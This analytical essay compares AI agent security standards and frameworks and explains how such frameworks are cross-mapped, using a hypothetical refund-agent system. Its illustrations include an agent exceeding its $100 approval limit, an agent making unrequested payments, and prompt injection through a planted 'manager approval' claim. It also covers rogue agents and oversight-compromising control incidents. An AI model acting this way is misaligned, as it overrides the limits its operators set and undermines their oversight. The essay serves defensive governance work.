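On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft revision of its attack taxonomy, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agent systems and how to mitigate them, and adds an index of such attacks. Comments are open until 18 December. The draft contains no overlay, but NIST begins its overlays by matching attacks to controls, so a better list of attacks on agents is sensible preparation for the agent overlay.

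The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to NIST's request for information on agent security. The most repeated requests included an overlay or profile for agents and a "deterministic" layer for enforcing policy, meaning ordinary code like the shop's comparison with $100.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's third design starts from security outcomes instead of listing or tailoring controls. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) takes the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary guide for security programmes of all kinds, and adds what an organisation should consider about AI when it pursues each one. The outcomes fall under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

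The draft's considerations cover three areas: protecting AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for cybersecurity ("Defend") and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). The refund agents belong mainly under Secure. If a fraudster used a model to write thousands of plausible complaints, the shop would also need Thwart. The draft proposes a priority for each outcome in each area, from 1 ("High") to 3 ("Foundational"). A security manager with an existing programme could use these priorities to decide what to do about AI first.

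NIST may drop the priorities altogether, which its *Discussion Essay* (2026), a paper for an April working session, names as the preferred option. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the December 2025 draft, and many people found the levels unclear, partly because "Foundational" was the lowest level but did not mean unimportant. The *Discussion Essay* argues that priorities differ between a hospital and a retailer, go out of date quickly and could clash with those in other profiles. A low ranking might also make it harder for a security team to get money for something its organisation badly needs.

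These are good reasons, but removing the priorities leaves organisations to work out their own from a long table of considerations. Small organisations and those struggling to keep up with AI are the least able to do this, and NIST reported in its summary of a January workshop that participants wanted practical help especially for them.

The same participants asked for more on agents and for guidance that was not too specific, two requests that will be hard to reconcile. NIST held another session on agents in May. It had planned an initial public draft for 2026, but in November 2026 the project's page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later draft. The preliminary text from December 2025 is therefore still the current version.

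### Familiar controls and unpredictable software

There is a strong case for building on existing controls, which are often enough for AI systems. According to the April essay, stakeholders consistently told NIST not to create something new for AI cybersecurity. The essay's example is encryption, which works the same way on a model's weights as on any other stored data. Much of the refund system is also ordinary software, including its accounts, its logs and the comparison with $100.

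But older controls rely on assumptions about how software behaves, and some of these are false for agents. The January outline recommends screening a model's input for system commands, much as security tools look for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form. Screening for SQL injection works because database commands follow a fixed grammar. Similar screening may suit a model that reads sensor data. The refund agent, however, reads free text, and an attacker could write "head office has already agreed to this" just as a customer might write it truthfully.

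Another assumption is that harm comes from unauthorised actions. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal incident definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The three $60 refunds are a small example. Nobody broke in, and the right agent used the right tool each time, so a system that monitors for intruders would not have flagged them.

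NIST's overlay outline warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter what a predictive model does, and Megas and colleagues describe AI behaviour as harder to predict than that of other computer systems. This makes it unsafe to assume, as security teams also tend to, that a program which passed its tests will behave the same way until someone makes a substantial change. The outline therefore extends an existing control, the analysis of a change's impact, to include model behaviour. This is a good use of the control because it keeps the procedure without relying on that assumption.

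The Profile's treatment of the remaining outcomes is less convincing. Where it found nothing specific to AI, it said "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Commenters objected that the phrase was ambiguous and could hide places where AI changes the risk. NIST now prefers "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", which is more accurate, but its preferred definition of that phrase adds that the existing programme is "sufficient for AI systems". Failing to identify a problem is weak evidence that none exists, particularly for agents, which the first draft covered thinly. NIST also considered a definition that told organisations to apply their safeguards to an AI system's "output and action channels", which for the refund agent would have included the payment tool.

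Familiar controls are most dependable where they don't rely on the model's judgement. A separate account for each agent and a cap on total refunds work equally well whether the refund agent is behaving sensibly or has been deceived. Controls that have to recognise a deceptive message, or that depend on the model continuing to behave as it did in testing, need new evidence before anyone relies on them for agents. One option in the April essay would have helped readers find these cases by replacing the priorities with a scale of how much AI changes the considerations for each outcome (minimal, significant or substantial), but NIST preferred a different option.

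## Control sets written for agents

NIST's overlay for agents is still a proposal, but other organisations have published documents specifically about agents, including a list of dangers, a standard with its own certificate, and guidance from the government of Singapore. These documents assume different things will go wrong. The best-known list is mostly about attackers who manipulate agents, while three US agencies have written practices for agents that exceed their instructions without being attacked.

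### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, a community of security volunteers, has long published a top ten list of security flaws in web applications. In December 2025, its generative AI project released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) reports that the list took more than a year and had over 100 contributors, and that a review board that included people from NIST and the European Commission evaluated it.

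| Risk | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Someone changes what the agent is trying to do, for example through text that it reads |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a tool it is allowed to use, but in a harmful way |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with access that it borrowed, inherited or should never have had |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A component from outside, such as a tool or another company's agent, is unsafe |
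| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that nobody meant it to run |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information gets into what the agent remembers or looks up, and affects later decisions |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An agent can't tell who sent a message or whether someone altered it |
| 8. Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to other agents and systems |
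| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People trust a persuasive agent too much and approve something harmful |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and does harm, perhaps while appearing to work normally |

The list fits the refund system well. Risk 6 covers a customer's false claim about a manager's approval reaching the shared memory. Risk 7, and arguably risk 3, covers the refund agent accepting that claim from the records agent as proof. A builder who had read the list would probably have examined the shared memory closely, which the general frameworks gave no particular reason to do.

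Each entry also suggests ways to prevent the problem, but the list ranks risks without setting requirements. It doesn't define what evidence a company should keep or how much prevention is enough. If one company followed the advice on memory by separating customers' claims from staff records and another did nothing, an auditor would have no basis for passing the first and failing the second. The list is therefore not a code of conduct, although the head of one security company called it "the first true code of conduct for these digital employees" in OWASP's launch statement.

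The ranking is also for agent applications in general, so the shop should reorder it to suit its own agents. Risk 5 hardly matters if they can't run code, but risk 2 is central because the refund agent's purpose is to use the payment tool. OWASP offers a longer document on threats and mitigations, and a practice application for training, FinBot. Others have used the ten risks to assess control sets, including in a gap analysis of AIUC-1.

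### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents with requirements that a company can meet or fail, and a certificate that depends on an outside audit and technical tests. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also works on insurance for agents. Its requirements fall into six domains, which arc42's *AIUC-1* glosses roughly as follows:

- **Data and privacy:** keeping the data that agents handle confidential and intact. The records agent shouldn't show one customer another's orders.
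- **Security:** protecting the agent against vulnerabilities and unauthorised access.
- **Safety:** preventing unintended and harmful actions.
- **Reliability:** consistent behaviour and proper recovery from errors. This domain includes a requirement to restrict unsafe tool calls, the closest match to a check in front of the payment tool.
- **Accountability:** audit trails, logs and human oversight.
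- **Society:** fitting the agent's behaviour to wider norms, ethics and regulation.

The owner of AIUC-1 decides which requirements are mandatory for a certificate and which are optional, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 an organisation chooses its own controls and justifies what it leaves out. A customer can therefore assume more about a company certified under AIUC-1 without reading its paperwork, but the mandatory requirements may suit some agents badly. The shop would also want to know which optional requirements its builder had met, because it can't tell from the certificate alone.

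AIUC-1's requirements resemble control objectives, with more concrete controls under them. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) separates the requirements that software can enforce from those for which people must produce the evidence. Builders using the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix have to do this sorting themselves.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so its size is hard to state. Aguardic counted 51 requirements in March 2026. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 items, labelled controls, for the 2026-01 version. Aguardic says the first-quarter update merged two requirements, which may explain some of the difference.

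The revision of 15 April 2026 was larger. According to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, it updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls. CraftedTrust reads the changes as a move towards approved interfaces, verified identities, logged actions and monitoring of third parties. It connects them with MCP, a common protocol for linking models to tools, and A2A, a protocol for sending messages between agents. This direction is sensible because, in the refund system, a refund agent that can verify that a message came from the records agent has good reason not to treat it as a manager's approval.

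Aguardic credits AIUC-1 to a consortium of more than 100 corporate security chiefs, with technical contributors from Cisco, MITRE, Stanford and Anthropic. arc42 warns that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by one small company. Both could be true, since a company can take advice from many people and still make the decisions itself. A builder who plans around the standard still depends on that company's decisions every three months.

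### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, wrote it. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes it as the world's first governance framework specifically for agents that plan, reason and act autonomously. The digital ministry (MDDI) presents it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, with technical and non-technical measures.

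The framework has four dimensions, which would apply to the shop like this:

1. **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The shop decides whether refunds are a suitable job for agents at all, then limits their autonomy and their access to tools and data.
2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** It names the people responsible and picks the points at which a person must approve an action.
3. **Implement technical controls and processes.** Its builder tests the agents before release, restricts what they can reach and monitors them afterwards.
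4. **Enable end-user responsibility.** The people who use the agents learn what the agents can do and where they tend to fail.

The second dimension is more useful to the shop than anything on oversight in the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. The framework recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments. It also advises organisations to check whether their human oversight still works, which is good advice for a manager who gets forty requests an hour. But every refund is a payment, so the shop still has to choose a threshold and a period.

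The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. The framework covers organisations that use a third party's agents as well as those that build their own. The $4,000 refund went out because the builder left the threshold blank and the shop assumed someone had set it. A shop in Singapore could not treat this as purely the builder's problem. It would do better to ask about the threshold before signing the contract, since it may be unable to inspect the builder's code later.

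Singapore's agentic AI framework mainly helps an organisation prepare for liability that comes from existing law. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* treats it as a best-practice guide. The regulator issued an updated version on 20 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, four months after the launch.

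### When an agent exceeds its instructions

An agent can also do damage without an attacker, a confused customer or a missing threshold. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which covers such cases. It contains ten voluntary practices and defines the terms "SI agents", "SI control incidents" and "SI control near-misses".

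An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures that define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. These measures may be implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it.

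Suppose the refund agent, unprompted, starts paying customers who never asked for a refund, because this closes complaints faster. That would be a control incident if the sums were significant, and the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as one example. A control near-miss is an occurrence that carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming an incident but did not become one. If the approval check held the payments and an engineer noticed forty of them in the queue, the shop would have had a near-miss and a useful warning about the agent.

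A cybersecurity incident happens to a system or its information, whereas in a control incident the AI system causes the problem. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. But an agent that sends unauthorised messages or moves a robot arm when it shouldn't may cause a control incident without a cybersecurity incident.

The NSA's announcement describes control incidents more loosely than the formal definition does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026). Under that wording, a refund agent deceived by a fraudster would count, and a breach with no effect outside a test environment might not. The formal definition excludes the first and includes the second, so organisations that record incidents should use it.

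The practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to deployers. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes a particular concern with undeployed models and models with reduced safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models. An online shop is therefore outside the main audience, although the NSA encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices.

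The ten practices follow the course of an incident:

- **Prepare:** (1) put technical controls in place; (2) make the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** (3) watch for unexpected activity; (4) test the monitors themselves and keep them secure.
- **Respond:** (5) gather, keep and study the evidence; (6) limit the damage and stop whatever the agents should not be doing.
- **Recover:** (7) check that the limits on the agents hold, and tighten them, before switching the agents back on.
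- **Report:** (8) work with the outsiders whom the incident affected; (9) tell the government; (10) share information with the public.

In Practice 7, the agencies want the organisation to check that its limits hold before it switches the agent back on. This step is easy to neglect. After the unrequested refunds, the shop would be tempted to delete the bad payments from the queue and restart the agent the same afternoon without checking.

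In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly fair, because nearly all the advice is for the organisation that runs the agent. A company whose systems someone else's agent has entered mostly has to hope that the operator tells it promptly. However, the agencies recommend that operators create channels for affected outsiders to report incidents, and all of practice 8 concerns those outsiders.

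### Links to cybersecurity outcomes

Each practice breaks down into numbered items, and most of those under practice 1 cite an outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. A security manager can therefore see which existing work an item extends. Some examples:

| Item | What it recommends | Outcome it cites |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Limit agents' access to what their tasks need | PR.AA-05: permissions follow least privilege and separation of duties |
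| 1.3 | Give agents instructions that state the scope of the task and its limits | None |
| 1.5 | Restrict network access, where possible to an approved list, and route it through a monitored gateway | PR.IR-01: the organisation protects networks from unauthorised access |
| 1.6 | Write a policy of responses to defined scenarios, with automated enforcement | None, only NIST's incident response guide |
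| 1.7 | Build ways to block, contain or terminate agent activity quickly | RS.MI-01: the organisation contains incidents |
| 1.9 | Test the control measures with people and AI systems before relying on them | ID.IM-02: tests and exercises lead to improvements |

The links show that much of agent control is ordinary security work for an unusual purpose. Under item 1.8, organisations should design their security on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Security teams have long assumed this about intruders, but few have had to assume it about their own organisation's software.

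Item 1.3 has no reference of any kind, probably because ordinary programs don't need to be told in words what their job covers, so a general cybersecurity framework didn't need an outcome about it. A company that checked its agents only against that framework could achieve every outcome without ever writing down what the agents were for.

This matters because the definition of a control incident depends on item 1.3. If the shop never stated whether the refund agent may offer refunds to people who haven't asked, its staff could disagree about whether the agent broke a rule or showed initiative. The word "implicit" in the definition supports the stricter reading but doesn't settle the question. Stating the scope also doesn't enforce it, which is the job of items 1.1 and 1.7. The shop's original instruction clearly told the agent to ask for approval above $100, and the agent still paid out $400.

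### Leaving out the attackers

The agencies treat an action that results from prompt injection, or from a model with a deliberate backdoor, as an instructed action, so it isn't the primary cause of a control incident. This is reasonable because when an agent misbehaves by itself, the developer needs to look at its training, instructions and limits, whereas after an attack the developer also needs to find the attacker. Security teams also already have a good deal of guidance on attacks.

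But the exclusion makes the definition a poor basis for a complete list of risks. The planted claim about a manager's approval falls outside it, although the shop would lose the same money as it would from the agent's own error. A shop that used only this definition to list its risks would miss most of what OWASP warns about. Using only OWASP's list would leave out less, because it includes rogue agents and covers cascading failures, which need no attacker. But that list still deals mainly with how outsiders subvert agents, so the shop needs both documents.

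Incident counts have the same problem. Even if developers faithfully reported every control incident, the total would exclude agents that someone had tricked, so it could fall while the overall damage from agents rose. If a risk assessor scored a control set against those reports, the score would not reflect how well the controls handled prompt injection.

The cause is often unclear at first. When $4,000 is missing, nobody at the shop knows whether the refund agent went wrong by itself or read something hostile in a complaint. The staff have to stop the payments and save the logs before they can classify the event. Some cases are also mixed, as when an outsider directs an agent to do one thing and it then does something else that nobody asked for. The phrase "primary cause" allows for mixed cases but doesn't settle how to classify them.

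The exclusion harms prevention less than it harms counting, because most items under practice 1, such as a quick way to cut an agent off from its tools, would also help against attackers.

NIST also takes a wider view in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Future work includes updating the general incident response guide and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A deployer such as the shop might get more from the updated guide than from the October practices.

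### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

The Cloud Security Alliance is extending its AI Controls Matrix to cover catastrophic risks, such as the loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour. *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), announced in April, sets out three tasks: identify which existing controls in the matrix are relevant to catastrophic risk, write new ones where there are critical gaps, and define the evidence and tests that an independent assessor would use. It describes many existing controls as too abstract to validate, too static to capture a system's behaviour as it runs, or too narrow to address failures that spread.

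There is no set of controls to adopt yet. The April announcement names some planned families (autonomy limits, tool governance and containment) and some planned evidence (runtime logs, results of adversarial tests and incident drills). It also gives a timetable:

| Period | Planned work |
|---|---|
| June to September 2026 | Write the controls and a catalogue of high-risk scenarios |
| October to December 2026 | Develop ways to test them |
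| January to June 2027 | Run pilot assessments and train assessors |
| July to December 2027 | Publish registry entries and a report on the state of these controls |

The plan has since become less definite. The project's page, Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, names Coefficient Giving as the founding funder and still gives December 2027 as the target for finishing, but schedules the writing from 2026 into 2027. In August, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) described three phases without dates: developing the controls, having an expert group review and stress-test them, and trying them in pilot audits of real systems.

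The refund system lacks some of the planned tests that it needs, even though the stakes are different. One is to verify that nobody can bypass the human approval step, and another is to show that an off-switch and a rollback work under pressure. Assessors would need to report the first carefully, because a test can show that certain attempts to bypass a control failed, but not that every attempt would. The project page also promises to "prove those controls work through pilot audits". Audits can establish that a control exists and that an assessor can check it. It is much harder to learn from a pilot whether the control would prevent a catastrophe, since presumably none will occur during the pilot.

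### What the shop gets from each

The agent documents help most with one question the general frameworks left open about the $100 rule, which is how software should tell a manager's approval from a note claiming one. OWASP's entries on memory and on messages between agents describe the danger, and the April revision of AIUC-1 puts more weight on verified identities, which are part of the remedy. Singapore's framework would help the shop with the manager's workload, because it treats oversight as something that can stop working. The October practices add a plan for when the refund agent misbehaves, including who can shut it down and what has to happen before it restarts. They give restarting more attention than any of the other documents do.

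The shop still has to choose between a limit per payment and a limit per customer. OWASP's entry on tool misuse might prompt a builder to think about a series of small refunds, since each is a permitted use of a permitted tool. AIUC-1's requirement on unsafe tool calls might do the same, if the assessor asked what "unsafe" meant over a month as well as for a single call. But a builder could read both and think only about single payments. These documents are specific to agents but not to money, so somebody who knows how refunds go wrong has to write the rule.

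### How often should a control set change?

ISO/IEC 42001 has kept the same text since December 2023, while AIUC-1 changes every quarter. Agents have changed a great deal since 2023, which is a good argument for quarterly updates. There was little reason for a standard to cover how one agent verifies another before builders commonly linked agents through shared protocols. Slow development has also left builders putting agents into use without the guidance they asked for, because NIST's overlay is unfinished.

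Frequent revision creates work, most of it for the people who use the standard. The 14 requirements in AIUC-1's April revision are more than a quarter of the total, on either count. If the shop compared a builder assessed in March with one assessed in May, the two would have been assessed against somewhat different requirements. A large software company can assign someone to follow the changes, but a builder with six employees may learn of them from a customer. Anyone who has matched AIUC-1 to another framework also has to recheck the match each quarter.

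A reasonable compromise is to keep the objectives steady and revise the tests and examples often. For example, the objective "No customer receives more than $100 in 30 days without a manager's verified approval" would have remained valid through every change in agent technology during 2026, but the list of ways to test it would have needed revision. The October practices tend toward this approach, since they were written in the expectation that new technical solutions will keep changing how organisations implement them.

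Keeping the objectives fixed and updating only the tests stops working when the system's structure changes. A company that moves from one agent to three needs a new objective for what the agents may accept from each other, which better tests of the old objectives can't provide. Owners of standards therefore can't keep objectives fixed for long, but they could change them once a year, with notice, and limit the quarterly updates to tests. Whatever the schedule, a certificate or contract should name the version it refers to, because "compliant with AIUC-1" meant something different in May 2026 than it did in March.

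## How frameworks are mapped onto one another

A builder that sells refund agents may have one customer who wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, another who wants AIUC-1 and a third who sends the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire. Meeting all three requests involves much of the same work, so the builder will look for a crosswalk, a table that shows which items of one framework correspond to which items of another. For some matched pairs, doing one item takes care of the other. People often assume this about matched pairs in general, but it is badly wrong for some of them.

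### How a crosswalk is made

Someone mapping one framework onto another splits each text into single requirements, compares them in pairs and records how the requirements in each pair are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024, IR 8477) sets out the method that NIST wants people to use for mappings to its security and privacy publications.

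Splitting matters because one sentence can contain several requirements. "The software holds refunds above $100 for a manager and logs the decision" contains two, and a builder could meet one without the other. But finer splitting creates more pairs to compare, and the AICM's 247 control objectives and the AI RMF's 72 subcategories already make 17,784. Scarfone and colleagues therefore advise mappers to choose the level of detail that users need and, in most cases, to record only the strongest direct relations. They also want the mapper to write down beforehand who will use the table and why, since a pair that helps a reader looking for background may be useless to an auditor.

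NIST's method includes several styles of mapping, one of which uses five relations from set theory. The table below illustrates these relations for requirement A, "A manager approves every refund above $100."

| Relation of A to B | Example of requirement B |
|---|---|
| Equal | Every refund above $100 needs a manager's approval |
| Subset | A manager approves every refund and every discount above $100 |
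| Superset | A manager approves every refund above $500 |
| Intersects | A manager approves every refund and every discount above $500 |
| No relationship | The shop encrypts its customer records |

The mapper also has to state whether the comparison concerns wording, meaning or results, because each can give a different answer. One NIST framework has an outcome about credentials for "users", and another has nearly the same sentence about "individuals". The two only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people. The comparison of results matters most for the shop, because the instruction to ask for approval and the code that holds the payment express the same rule but have different results.

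Control titles are a particularly poor guide to what controls require. The German cloud standard C5 has a criterion called "Access to cloud customer data", which requires the provider to notify customers within 72 hours when someone accesses their data. The Art of Service's *What We Found Re-Judging 23,000 Control Mappings*, a vendor's account of errors in its own product, reports that the product had matched this criterion to access restrictions in eight other frameworks.

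The five set relations also cannot express contradictions. If one text requires the shop to keep refund logs for five years and another requires it to delete customer data after one, a mapper could only record an overlap. NIST's "supportive" style does include a "contrary" relation. It also lets the mapper record that one item is an example of how to achieve another, an essential part of it, or a prerequisite for it. For instance, the three agents need separate accounts before a log can reliably show which agent acted.

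Many published crosswalks list only the pairs, without stating how the items in each pair are related. Such a table can point readers to more information, but the builder can't use it to decide which requirements it may skip. Scarfone and colleagues recommend giving a reason for each relation and having other experts review a sample before the mapper does the rest.

### Direction and chains

The overlap between two frameworks can't be given as a single figure, because it depends on the direction of the mapping. A builder that holds every refund above $100 also meets a rule to hold refunds above $500, but the reverse may not be true. The Art of Service gives 4.3% for the mapping from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to SP 800-53, and 35% for the reverse. These figures are the vendor's own judgements, but a large difference is plausible because SP 800-53 covers security in great depth,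 while the GDPR has an article on security and many rules on other matters, such as consent.

It is also risky to join two crosswalks to make a third. Suppose three frameworks contain these items:

- **A:** Managers approve large refunds, and the system logs each approval.
- **B:** The system logs each approval and each login.
- **C:** The system logs each login and locks an account after five failed attempts.

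A can overlap B and B can overlap C even if A and C have nothing in common. Some relations do chain, such as subsets. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, provided that the mappers compared the same thing each time. But people often link many frameworks through one broad central item, such as "people oversee the system". An off-switch for the refund agent and a manager's approval of large refunds both fit inside that item, yet the off-switch gives a company no evidence of any approvals.

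A chain of mappings can also lack the data needed to follow it from end to end. In *Your ATs to Ts*, Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025) searched existing mappings for routes from attack techniques to security tasks for software supply chains. They found 125 possible routes, but only 17 had data at every step.

### The AICM gap table

Bregkou's announcement of AICM v1.1 compares the 247 AICM controls with five other texts. For each control, it records whether each text covers that control fully (no gap), partly (partial gap) or not at all (full gap). BSI AIC4 is a German government catalogue for AI cloud services.

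| Text compared with the AICM | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1 (second quarter of 2026) | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST AI RMF and generative AI profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

The 85 full gaps for the EU AI Act are AICM controls that have no counterpart in the Act. The table doesn't count duties in the Act that the AICM lacks. A catalogue of 1,000 different controls that included all 247 from the AICM would therefore show no gaps, even though the AICM would lack the other 753.

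The table therefore suits a builder that already follows one of the five texts and wants to know how much more the AICM would require. A builder that has adopted the AICM and wants to prepare for the AI Act needs a table showing how much of the Act the AICM covers. Bregkou nevertheless cites the 59% when recommending the AICM as an "implementation bridge" for ISO/IEC 42001. The recommendation may well be good, but the 59% isn't evidence for it, because that figure measures how much of the AICM appears in the ISO/IEC standard.

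The AIUC-1 row looks worse than it should. Of its 104 full gaps, 97 are general controls on matters such as physical security, staff and business continuity, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to ISO 27001, ISO 27701 and SOC 2, three established schemes for security and privacy. Without those 97, there are 150 controls left to compare:

| AIUC-1 row | Controls compared | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
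|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 247 | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| Without the 97 deliberate exclusions | 150 | 70 (47%) | 73 (49%) | 7 (5%) |

The seven remaining full gaps include the lack of a dedicated control against prompt injection, which probably matters most for the refund system, and the lack of a control on testing the response to AI incidents. The partial gaps are harder to interpret because the counts don't show whether a control is nearly complete or barely present.

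If the shop's builder also has ISO 27001 certification that covers the refund system, the second row is fairer. If the builder has only AIUC-1, those 97 controls may be unchecked, and the first row is closer to the truth. The recalculated figures aren't comparable with the rest of the published table. According to Bregkou, the NIST documents and the AI Act also leave infrastructure security to other texts, but the announcement doesn't count those exclusions.

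In the ISO/IEC 42001 row, by contrast, only five AICM controls show a full gap. This is surprisingly few, since much of the AICM is general cloud security and the standard's annex has just 38 controls for AI. The method may explain it. The draft released for public review in 2025, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping*, compared the AICM with ISO/IEC 42001 "complemented by ISO 27001 and 27002", which are general security standards. When the Cloud Security Alliance released the finished mapping for version 1.0, it mentioned only pointers to those two standards where they might close partial gaps. It is therefore unclear how much they improved the result, but the ISO row may include coverage from other standards that the AIUC-1 row doesn't.

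The Alliance scored its own catalogue, so it has an interest in showing that the AICM goes further than others. Its summary ratings also involve judgement beyond the counts. AIUC-1 gets four stars and the AI Act three, although AIUC-1 has more full gaps. Bregkou reasonably attributes this to the deliberate exclusions, but the announcement has no figures on how often independent scorers agreed.

### Why matching text does not transfer compliance

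Dhiman argues that crosswalks between ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the AI Act obscure three differences that even careful mapping cannot remove.

The first is legal status. Suppose the lender from the earlier example holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a crosswalk matches the standard's control on responsible use with the Act's Article 14 on human oversight. The certificate carries no presumption of conformity, so from December 2027 an authority can still ask whether people can oversee this particular loan system effectively. The lender can't rely on the certificate alone to show that they can, though an authority could reasonably look at the audited records. Dhiman therefore goes slightly too far in calling it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance.

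The Act is also the only one of these texts that governs particular systems. A company-wide policy on data quality may satisfy the standard, but Article 10 of the Act concerns the data used to develop a specific system, such as a loan model. A company with twenty systems may therefore need a separate record for each, even if one policy covers them all. The same record may also serve several requirements.

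Finally, they differ in their idea of risk. An assessment under the AI RMF might find that little risk remains in the loan system after testing, but the system would still be high-risk under the Act, which assigns that status from a list. The refund system could cause large measured losses and still face almost no duties under the Act. Dhiman recommends recording each verdict separately instead of combining them into one score.

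Legal status is the most serious of these objections. The other two make mapping take more work, but a company can deal with them by keeping records for each system and noting which definition of risk it used.

### One library of controls

Dhiman still favours a single library of controls and a single body of evidence. Otherwise, the security team works towards the ISO certificate, engineers follow the AI RMF and lawyers read the Act, and each group keeps its own list of AI systems and risk register. These records soon become inconsistent. With one library, the lender could keep one log of loan decisions and of the people who reversed them, and show it to a certification auditor, a business partner and an EU authority. Each would still reach a separate conclusion. This seems the right answer to the objection about legal status, because the company reuses the evidence without claiming that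 one approval implies another. However, Dhiman's model is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested it in a long-term field study.

*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) builds a library of this kind for AI in road transport. It extracts 154 obligations (55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from the AI RMF) and merges them into 12 controls with 20 supporting documents. Two obligations can merge only if they require the same action on the same object. The paper then compares the evidence each needs and checks whether one is stricter, meaning that anything that satisfies it would also satisfy the other.

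Their data example starts with twelve obligations about datasets. Some require the data to be relevant and complete, while others require examining it for unfair bias. These are different actions, so the group becomes two controls. The data quality control uses the Act's wording, which is the most detailed, and links back to the ISO and NIST items. The Act's permission to process sensitive personal data to detect bias has no equivalent in the other texts, so it stays separate. One data quality report serves both controls.

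The human oversight requirements were harder to merge. The Act requires powers to intervene, while the ISO/IEC standard requires a documented process. Neither covers the other, so the researchers kept both. For the refund system, that would mean a working way to hold large payments and a written procedure for the managers who review them.

Butt and colleagues calculated that, for deployments spanning vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud, the library needed 45.9% fewer documents than separate sets for each framework. The deployments were scenarios in a software tool, and the separate sets were lists the researchers drew up, so real savings could be smaller or larger. The tool also confirmed that all 154 obligations link to a control, which helps catch forgotten items but doesn't test whether the links are right. For example, the catalogue cites ISO/IEC 42001 controls numbered up to A.18,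 but the standard's annex stops at A.10.

Using the strictest requirement everywhere also creates unnecessary work. The refund system isn't high-risk under the AI Act, but if a library always adopted the Act's wording, the shop would have to do most of the paperwork for a high-risk system. A better library would record which systems each requirement applies to, so the shop could use the lighter version where the law allows it.

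Libraries also go out of date. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes Credo AI's Unified Control Framework, which has 42 controls for 50 risk scenarios, as the most mature example its author knows. The Unified Control Framework's creators validated it against the Colorado AI Act, which the state has since replaced, so a company there would need a new mapping. Its scope also excludes any independent check on whether the people named in a control carry it out.

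### How far mappers agree

If a crosswalk records facts about two texts, two people who map them independently should produce roughly the same crosswalk. Few people have tested this. Butt and colleagues plan to measure agreement between human raters but haven't yet done so.

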